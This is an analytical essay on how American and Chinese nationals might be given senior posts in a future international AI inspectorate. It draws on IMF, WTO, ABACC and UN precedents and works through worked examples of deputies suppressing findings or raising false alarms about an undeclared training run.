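The American deputy at the IMF outranks the Chinese one. The American is second only to the Managing Director and takes charge when that post is vacant. The first Chinese deputy, Zhu Min, was appointed in July 2011, according to Caixin Global's *PBOC Official Tapped to Be Next IMF Deputy Managing Director* (2021). The IMF created an extra deputy post for him, so no other country lost a place.

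All the Chinese deputies have had senior government careers. Li Bo was deputy governor of China's central bank before he moved to the IMF (IMF, 2021). In October 2026 the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, proposed Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, as Li's successor. Liao would be the fourth Chinese national in the post, according to Yicai Global's *IMF Nominates China’s Vice Finance Minister Liao Min* (2026).

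The deputies direct substantial work. According to Du (2026), in *IMF第四位中国籍副总裁落定，财政部廖岷将履新*, Li oversaw the IMF's dealings with about 90 member countries and its work on stablecoins. He also led efforts to use AI in the fund's lending and its reviews of economies. He could influence much of the staff's work, but he had no vote on the Executive Board, which represents the member states and approves loans. The United States has about 16.5 percent of members' votes, enough to block changes that need an 85 percent majority, and it would keep that power if it lost the deputy's post.

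American cooperation with the IMF has varied while Americans held the post of First Deputy Managing Director. In 2010 members agreed to double their financial subscriptions and increase China's share, but Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, although an American held the post throughout. This delayed an increase in China's voting power by five years, and the new Deputy Managing Director from China could not end the delay.

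China's cooperation with the IMF improved before it had a deputy there. China had held up the fund's annual reviews of its economy after the fund decided in 2007 to scrutinize exchange rates more closely. The reviews resumed in 2009, and in 2010 China allowed the fund to publish the staff's report. Zhu became a deputy in 2011, so his appointment cannot have caused the improvement, though Chinese officials may have cooperated partly because they hoped for a larger role.

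An official of one power can preside over a report that helps its rival, as happened at the IMF in 2019. On 5 August the US Treasury labelled China a currency manipulator. Four days later the IMF published a report concluding that the value of China's currency in 2018 had been broadly in line with economic fundamentals. David Lipton, an American and former Treasury official, was the IMF's acting Managing Director at the time. He did not stop the report, though the staff had done the work before the Treasury's announcement, so he did not have to write a rebuttal.

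An American in the post has not always satisfied the US government. In April 2025 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the IMF spent too much time on climate and gender and should be more critical of China's economic policies. The First Deputy Managing Director at the time was Gita Gopinath, an Indian-born American economist who had come from academia. She left that summer, and in September the IMF (2025) announced that Georgieva had proposed Katz, Bessent's chief of staff, to succeed her. Reuters' Acharya and Jackson described Katz as Bessent's "point person on China".

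The same thing happened at the WTO in 2025. The Biden administration had nominated the American deputy, Angela Ellard. Her successor, Nordquist, came from the Trump White House, and Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, called the appointment a tilt towards Washington. Both changes are consistent with the earlier point that a compatriot reassures a government only if the government trusts that person.

China's WTO post has been steadier. Yi Xiaozhun became the first Chinese deputy in 2013, and Zhang succeeded him in 2021. The Director-General gave Zhang another four years in 2025, according to Arbiterz's *Dr. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala Appoints American as New WTO Deputy Director-General*. The deputies supervise parts of the secretariat. Panels of experts, not the deputies, rule on trade disputes, and until 2019 a losing state could appeal to an Appellate Body.

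The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear cases. An American was a deputy the whole time. Three years later, also with an American deputy in post, the United States rejected panel rulings that its steel and aluminium tariffs broke WTO rules. In September 2025 Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the WTO's leadership, reported that the United States had not paid its dues for two years.

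China generally changed the specific measures that WTO rulings condemned, both before and after 2013. It lost a case over car parts in 2008 and changed its rules the next year. After losing another over rare earths in 2014, it dropped its export quotas. American officials complain that China complies narrowly while continuing the policies behind such measures, a complaint that predates Yi's appointment. China has no comparable record of withholding its dues. Having a deputy therefore made no obvious difference to either country's conduct, though other changes in these years, including a trade war between the two, could hide a small effect.

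### Advice or a veto

The American and Chinese deputies at the IMF and WTO can advise and manage, and U Thant's advisers could advise, but none of these officials has had the power to block a decision alone. Khrushchev wanted officials who each had that power. The difference matters most when a finding concerns the home state of an official who must approve it.

Suppose three heads of an inspectorate must all approve each finding. Two of them accept 90 percent of the well-founded findings against the third head's home state, and the third accepts 20 percent. The inspectorate can publish at most 20 percent of those findings, however honest the other two are. If the third head can only advise, the other two can publish any finding they both accept and attach the third's objection.

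A distrustful government gets less from advice than from a veto, and it may get almost nothing if the head of the organisation stops listening, as Moscow found when U Thant let his advisers' meetings lapse. An adviser with a guaranteed right to see drafts and record a dissent would be harder to ignore, but still could not protect the home state from an adverse finding.

### Watching a rival or guarding one's own side

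ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Two deputies of equal rank could instead each supervise inspections of their own country. Kleine's theory implies that great powers would find this trade attractive, since each would gain control over the findings about itself. Both arrangements look balanced on an organisation chart, but officials have an incentive to find a rival's violations and to overlook their own country's.

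In the earlier example, inspectors caught 16 of 20 violators among 100 developers, and a biased deputy suppressed half of those findings. A developer with a clean report then had a 13 percent chance of being a violator. Suppose that a rival deputy sees every draft and restores 6 of the 8 suppressed findings. The inspectorate then reports 14 violators and gives 86 clean reports, 6 of them to violators. The chance that a developer with a clean report is a violator falls to 7 percent.

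The rival deputy's bias could also lead to false findings. If the deputy pushed through false findings against 4 innocent developers, 4 of the 18 adverse reports would be wrong. ABACC has some protection against this because inspectors can remeasure uranium and the IAEA can check the result. A disputed judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous would be harder to settle by rechecking. Rival inspectors might also learn trade secrets, which is a bigger problem for AI developers than for two countries that had already toured each other's plants.

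### Two members or many

Argentina and Brazil are ABACC's only members, so equal posts represent every member. The IMF and WTO each have more than 160 members, most of which will never have a national among the deputies. Giving the United States and China matching posts would balance the two against each other, but not against other states.

The two powers might even prefer to protect each other. Suppose each loses 10 from an adverse finding about itself and gains 6 from one about its rival. If the inspectorate publishes one finding against each, both are 4 worse off. If their deputies agree to bury both findings, neither loses anything, and the other members never learn of either violation. The deputies would have reason to expose each other only if the gain from a rival's embarrassment exceeded 10, or if they expected someone else to find out. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's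 nuclear facilities, have that second reason because the IAEA inspects them too.

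## Designs for American and Chinese posts in an AI inspectorate

No AI inspectorate exists yet, so no government has had to decide how to staff one. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The proposed framework includes common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. His successor will have to pursue the idea. "Independent oversight" might mean inspectors with a right of entry, or only a panel that reviews companies' own tests.

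The United States and China have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under such an arrangement, nobody checks what each government chooses to report about itself.

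In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also announced a Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes it as the first body proposed to anchor a second centre of AI governance. If China disliked the posts it was offered in an inspectorate, it could put its effort into that organisation instead. But it would still need inspectors if it wanted to know what American developers were doing.

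### What draft treaties provide for senior staff

Two draft treaties describe how an inspectorate might be organised. In both, the article that creates the organisation provides for a Director-General and the same seven divisions. It provides for no deputies and sets no nationality rules.

The earlier draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its *Article III* would create a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other states. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto. A two-thirds majority could appoint or recall the Director-General, and a simple majority could approve a challenge inspection.

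Eight other members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the objections of both governments. Either government would have good reason to ask for a senior post, because it would have no other way to stop an unwelcome inspection.

The later draft would give the two powers far more control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China. The two would jointly appoint the Director-General, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where these researchers work, kept the veto in its *Summary* (2026).

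In this draft, American and Chinese nationals would be close to the evidence without holding senior posts. The draft would ban any training run (the process of creating or improving a model) that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to give written approval at the site. The two countries could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. The technical staff would have to pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to both governments.

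A deputy's post would add little to these powers. A government would already receive all the information, so having a deputy would not bring it any earlier. The government also would not need a deputy to block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because such inspections would require the consent of the whole council.

Even without a nationality rule, governments could reserve posts by custom. A candidate for Director-General would need both American and Chinese support, just as a candidate for UN Secretary-General needs the permanent members' support. The candidate could promise posts in return, because the Director-General would have the power to create and disband divisions.

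*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes five phases leading to an International AI Agency. Government AI safety institutes would first test models together and share information, and trial inspections of data centres would begin only in the fifth phase. Governments would therefore have some time to observe one another's experts before choosing deputies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes a joint project to build advanced AI, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Its members would have to agree on both who runs the developer and who inspects it.

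### The UN scientific panel's limit on nationality

The UN already has a nationality rule for one AI body, which caps every country's share of members instead of reserving places. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot join. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, both when nominated and throughout their terms.

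The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. China calls itself a developing country, so the rule allowed an American and a Chinese co-chair. The members instead elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. A UN Under-Secretary-General coordinates the panel's secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

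A cap works well for a group of equals. Two Americans among 40 members cannot control a report, but a single American deputy might be the only senior official to read a draft closely. The panel's job is also easier than an inspectorate's because it summarises published research on civilian uses of AI and does not accuse anyone. Even so, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for not explaining how it secures its independence.

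The cap on shared affiliations may be more useful to an inspectorate than the cap on nationality. A nationality cap would not prevent an American and a Canadian who had both spent their careers at the same developer from dominating the reports on that developer. The founders could limit how many senior staff had recently worked for any one company.

### How AI inspection differs from nuclear inspection

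The IAEA has kept Americans, Russians and Chinese out of the top safeguards post. Those governments lose little by this because IAEA inspectors spend most of their effort in other countries. An AI inspectorate would spend most of its effort in the United States and China, so excluding their nationals from the inspections department would shut both governments out of decisions about their most valuable companies.

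Much of the expertise is also in those companies. Scher and colleagues collected the published contributor lists for six leading models. The three lists from American companies name 2,164 people, and the three from Chinese companies name 544. The lists cover models of different ages. They also do not give nationalities, so they do not show how many contributors are American or Chinese. Some are certainly from other countries, and an inspectorate could recruit them. But it would struggle to assess an advanced training run without anyone who had worked for an American or Chinese developer.

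The evidence would be easier to steal than nuclear material, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for larger training runs, and to hand over copies of the model on request. They would also forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. But if the organisation kept copies of models at its headquarters, a deputy with access to them could do more damage than any inspector.

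Inspectors would need such access only for some questions. They could examine a company's electricity use, chips and network traffic to learn whether it had run an undeclared training job, but they would need the model itself to judge whether it was dangerous. A deputy could therefore supervise much of the work on computing limits without seeing weights or code, but could not supervise work on dangerous abilities in the same way.

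American accusations of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, show how little the two countries trust each other with such secrets. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

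Distillation requires only the answers a model gives its users. American officials who consider distillation a serious loss would expect far worse from a Chinese deputy who could read a company's training code. Chinese officials might fear that an American deputy would use chip records to help enforce US export controls. Either government might refuse to admit inspectors because of the other's deputy, even if it was satisfied with its own.

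### An undeclared training run under five designs

Suppose the United States, China and sixty other states have founded an inspectorate with a head from a third country and adopted the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A company has declared that one of its data centres only runs finished models for customers. Customer demand normally rises and falls during the day, but the centre's electricity use stayed high and steady for twelve days. The company says it was testing its cooling system, but the analysts suspect an undeclared training run.

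Twelve days could be long enough to break the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A data centre with 2,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, each working at half its peak speed, would perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and pass the limit in 11.7 days. The analysts want to make a surprise visit and, if they can confirm their suspicion from the logs, report a violation. The data centre is in Texas in one version of the case and in the Chinese province of Guizhou in the other.

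The table compares five ways to staff the inspectorate. "Home" refers to the country where the data centre is.

| Design | What the home government could learn from its national | Who could stop the report | Likely reaction of the other power | Likely reaction of third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese deputies run inspections | The planned visit, the evidence and the draft | The deputy in charge, unless the head intervenes | Distrusts any clean report | Distrust clean reports and accusations alike |
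| They run only administration or technical support | Possibly the visit, from travel bookings | Only the head | Accepts an adverse report; may suspect a tip-off after a clean one | Mostly trust the report |
| Both deputies must sign findings | The evidence and the draft | Either deputy | Treats a missing signature as a cover-up | Receive no report to judge |
| Either deputy may dissent but not block | The evidence and the draft | Only the head | Dismisses the home deputy's dissent | Can compare the finding with the dissent |
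| No senior American or Chinese staff; an advisory board instead | A summary, shortly before the report goes out | Only the head | Has no home deputy to blame | Trust the report most, if they trust the staff's competence |

If the two deputies run inspections, they have to divide the work. The American could supervise inspections in the United States, but that would reassure only Washington. If that deputy cleared the Texas data centre, China would suspect a cover-up, and as the earlier calculation showed, even an honest deputy's clean reports lose value when others doubt the deputy. The deputies could instead supervise inspections in each other's countries, much as ABACC sends inspectors across the border. An accusation against the Texas company would then come from a Chinese official, and the American government could easily dismiss it. The American deputy could not vouch for the finding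 without having seen the evidence.

Keeping the deputies in administration or technical support would work only if the founders defined those jobs narrowly. Of the seven divisions in the two draft treaties, only Administration and Finance is clearly remote from the evidence. Technical Reviews would probably assess models, though its name suggests a support service. Information Consolidation would receive governments' intelligence and, in the later draft, reports from whistleblowers. An engineer in Guizhou would take a great risk by reporting the undeclared run to a division with a Chinese head.

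The inspections department could book its own travel and run its own computer network, so that an American head of administration would not see bookings for flights to Texas. Each government would get a prestigious post to show its legislature, but little reassurance about how the staff treated its companies.

Requiring two signatures would protect violators. In the Texas case, the American deputy could keep asking for more tests without ever refusing to sign. The Chinese deputy would know the draft report existed and might leak it. Washington would then call the leak a Chinese fabrication, and the other members would have no official report to settle the matter.

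Scher and colleagues would also require American and Chinese approval, but mainly for training runs. If two inspectors disagree about whether to permit a run, it does not start, whereas a disagreement between two deputies about publishing a finding keeps the violation secret. Blocking a run is the cautious outcome, though a government could abuse the rule to hold back a rival's developers. The founders could make the publication rule safer by sending every unsigned draft to the governing board after, say, thirty days, but a deputy could then only delay a finding.

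A right to dissent would let each government object to a report without being able to block it. The American deputy could write, for example, that a cooling test explained the electricity records, and the board would receive that explanation with the analysts' reply. OPCW inspectors already have a similar right to attach differing observations to their reports. The deputy would see the draft before the board did and might warn Washington. By then the inspectors would have copied the logs, so the warning would help the company prepare a defence but not hide the evidence. The deputies would have to stay out of choosing sites, because a warning before an inspection could give a company time to hide evidence.

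Governments might press their deputies to dissent every time. Readers would soon ignore a deputy who always did. A deputy who sometimes accepted findings against the home state would be more persuasive, but would need some protection from its government's anger.

An advisory board would let the United States and China exert influence from outside the staff, as UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners did for governments in the Iraq inspections. Its members might receive a summary of the Texas finding two weeks before the governing board does, and comment on it. They would not know about the visit in advance or see the company's code. American and Chinese specialists could still work as analysts under third-country managers. The head would lose a senior colleague who understood how Washington or Beijing was likely to react. That understanding was one of Charles Duelfer's most useful contributions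 at UNSCOM. Either power could also complain that people with no experience of advanced AI had misread the evidence.

### False alarms from a rival's deputy

Clean reports are less reliable when a deputy protects the home state, and adverse reports are less reliable when a deputy wants to embarrass a rival. None of the five designs automatically prevents the second problem.

Suppose that one country has 100 data centres, 20 of them violators, and that inspectors detect 16 of the 20 (80 percent), as in the earlier example. But now they also wrongly accuse 4 of the 80 innocent centres (5 percent). Of the 20 adverse findings, 16 are right, so an adverse finding is 80 percent reliable.

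Now the rival's deputy encourages the analysts to treat every odd electricity record as a violation, and the false-alarm rate rises to 20 percent. The inspectors still make 16 correct findings, but they also accuse 16 innocent centres, so an adverse finding is only 50 percent reliable. A company in Texas that had carried out a secret training run could plausibly say that half of the Chinese deputy's accusations were false.

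The problem is worse when most companies comply. If only 5 of the 100 centres are violators, the inspectors make 4 correct findings and, at the 5 percent rate, between 4 and 5 false ones. Reliability is 46 percent even without a biased deputy, and it falls to 17 percent at the 20 percent rate.

The home state's deputy can help here if the design allows dissent, because even a deputy who is heavily biased towards home provides useful information by occasionally agreeing. In the example with 16 correct and 16 false findings, suppose that the home deputy objects to 60 percent of the correct findings and 90 percent of the false ones. The deputy then accepts 8 findings on average, of which 6.4 are correct, so an accepted finding has an 80 percent chance of being correct. A finding to which the deputy objects has a 40 percent chance.

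Checks by outsiders would work better. Suppose a laboratory in a third country reviews the same 32 findings and confirms 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the false ones. On average, it would confirm 14.4 correct findings and 1.6 false ones, so 90 percent of the confirmed findings would be correct. The inspectorate would lose the other 1.6 correct findings. This assumes that the laboratory's errors are independent of the inspectorate's. If it used the same ambiguous electricity records and the same method, it might repeat the inspectorate's mistakes.

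### Safeguards on the posts

If the founders reserved posts, they could attach conditions that made the holders less dependent on their governments and limited what the holders could do. Each condition has a drawback, and some would make a post much less attractive to a great power.

A fixed term would help only if it was not renewable. A deputy who hopes for a second term has to please whoever decides on it, which in practice may include the home government. A single five-year term would remove that incentive, but the deputy would still need another job afterwards. The inspectorate could therefore pay departing deputies for a year or two on condition that they did not work for a government or an AI developer in that period.

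Several nominees would be better than one, since the head could reject a candidate whose only qualification was loyalty to the government, but a government could still nominate only loyalists. The head would have a real choice if any American could apply for the American post and any Chinese national for the Chinese one. The UN panel's open call is a model, because the Secretary-General had to consider governments' nominations but could recommend other applicants.

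A ban on secondment would stop the home government from paying the deputy or recalling them to a government job. Vladimir Yakimetz lost his UN post in 1983 after breaking with the Soviet government, which had seconded him. In a similar dispute, a deputy employed directly by the inspectorate would have a stronger claim to stay. But the ban would exclude some of the best candidates, because many experts in government would not resign without a right to return. It also would not prevent threats to a deputy's family or security clearance.

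Recusal from home-state cases would keep the American deputy away from the Texas file. But if the Chinese deputy took it over, the risk would be a false alarm instead of a cover-up, so the file should go to an official from a third country. The same concern applies to an American deputy who handles the Guizhou file, so both deputies might have to withdraw from both countries' cases. If 80 of 100 inspected data centres were in the two countries, such a strict rule would leave each deputy with 20 cases, few of them involving the leading developers, and make running inspections a largely ceremonial job.

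Limiting access to data would prevent the most harmful leaks and harm the inspectorate less. In Scher and colleagues' draft, staff would examine developers' data under supervision, often at the site, with their access logged. The founders could go further and give deputies only the analysts' conclusions and a description of the evidence. In the Texas case, the Chinese deputy would learn that the electricity records suggested training but would not receive the company's code. These limits would be of little use if the inspectorate passed everything it received to both governments, as the same draft requires. The founders would have to choose between protecting companies' secrets from rival governments and letting those governments check all the evidence themselves.

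An expiry date would stop a temporary concession from becoming a permanent custom. The treaty could reserve the two posts for ten years and then open them to every nationality, unless two-thirds of the members voted to extend the reservation. If the reservation instead continued until the members voted to end it, the United States and China could keep the posts by persuading the others to do nothing. The UN panel's terms of reference do not lapse automatically, although its founding resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider them at its 82nd session. The expiry rule would also have to stop the head from appointing another American or Chinese national to the same post every time.

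### Whether the two powers would refuse

One objection is that neither power would join on such terms, and the American record on the UN's scientific panel on AI supports it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach". The panel has no power to inspect anyone, and two of its 40 members came from American nominations, according to IISD.

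Having two Americans on the panel did not win over the American government, but this was a weak test of whether posts secure acceptance. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the government could not rely on them to protect its interests. The diplomat objected that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, so more Americans might have made no difference. In November the United States also opposed a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI, this time alongside many other countries. A committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union also objected and that Japan, Switzerland and Norway voted against the draft. Canada, speaking for Australia and New Zealand as well, said its objections were mainly procedural.

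Each power might still accept limits on its own deputy in return for the same limits on its rival's. Suppose an unrestricted deputy brings its home government 3 units of benefit and does the rival government 5 units of harm. With two unrestricted deputies, each government is 2 units worse off than with none, so both would gain from safeguards that reduced the benefit and the harm to zero. The distillation dispute suggests that American officials would consider a Chinese deputy with access to code very harmful.

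The argument fails if each government values the protection its own deputy provides more than it fears the rival's deputy. If each lost only 2 from the rival's deputy, both would be 1 better off without safeguards, and the other members would bear the harm. Those members would then have to decide how much to concede.

The two powers could more easily accept a fixed term, a choice of nominees and an expiry date than recusal or limits on data access, because the first three would still leave each with a national in the post for years. Recusal and limits on data access would deny each power much of the reassurance and early information it might want from the post, but they also do the most to protect findings and trade secrets. The other members could, for example, agree to a longer reservation but insist on recusal.

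Another option is to offer the United States and China more influence on the governing board instead of among the staff. Scher and colleagues propose an extreme version, in which both have a veto. A veto could block action against a violator just as effectively as a deputy could, but the other board members would know who had used it, whereas they might not find out about a deputy who had quietly softened a draft. A more limited version could let each power delay a decision for a month if it explained why in writing, but not withhold a finding from the members.

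If the two powers refused every condition, they could still sign a bilateral agreement to send their own inspectors to each other's data centres. Neither would then need a deputy in an international secretariat, but other states would have to rely on what the American and Chinese governments chose to tell them about the data centres in Texas and Guizhou.
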